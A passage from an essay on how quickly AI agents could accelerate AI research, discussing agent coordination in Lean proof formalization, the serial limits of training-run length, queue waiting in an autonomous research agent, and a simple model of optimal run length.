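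Integrating the agents' work took very little effort in these projects. Once the agents had the exact statement of an intermediate result, one agent could prove it while others used it, and Lean checked whether the pieces fitted together. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a coordination tool that kept statements and proofs in separate files, tracked the links between them and helped agents find results they could reuse. The tool is parallelization technology in Trammell's sense.

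Mathematicians had also worked out both proofs in advance, so the agents largely knew which intermediate results they needed. AI researchers usually have no such plan. Two changes that each improve a model may not work together, and testing the combination takes chips and time. The proofs show that dozens of agents can cooperate on a huge project when the work divides cleanly and the results are easy to check. Some AI research, such as making a program faster without changing its output, fits those conditions better than the search for a new training method does.

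### How long a training run takes

Even with perfect coordination, some steps would have to happen in order. Those in a leading training run are an example, and such a run can take three months or more. Each step adjusts the model's parameters slightly, and the next step starts from the new values. More chips can process more examples in each step, but step 1,000 still can't start until step 999 is finished. A run of 500,000 steps at ten seconds each takes 58 days. Trammell points out that adding chips lets a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but shortening each one requires better technology, such as faster chips.

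Experiments also involve a lot of waiting. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent several weeks looking for better model designs. About 90% of that time went on training models or waiting in a queue. If the agent's own work took up the other 10%, an infinitely fast agent would have taken only about 10% less time. More chips could have shortened the queue, but not the steps within each run.

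The length of a training run is partly a choice. Developers with a fixed deadline can start immediately with today's algorithms, or wait for better ones and train for less time. If software improves at a steady continuous rate g and the number of chips stays fixed, the best compromise is a run that lasts 1/g. At that length, one more day of waiting improves the software by the same percentage as it shortens the run. This gives:

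| Pace of software progress | Best length of run |
|---|---|
| 3 times better each year | 11 months |
| 10 times better each year | 5 months |
| Ten times as fast as the first row | 33 days |

Growing budgets and better chips further shorten the best length for a training run. Chan and colleagues cite Emberson and Edelman's 2025 forecast that leading runs will probably stop getting longer by around 2027. In a takeoff, developers would have a reason to make runs much shorter, since a model that trained for three months would be out of date before it was finished.

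On the same chips, a training run a tenth as long as the last one does a tenth as much computing, so it produces a better model only if software has become more than ten times as efficient since then. Ord's minimum loop time would therefore depend on the shortest run that still produces a better model, which could take much less than three months.
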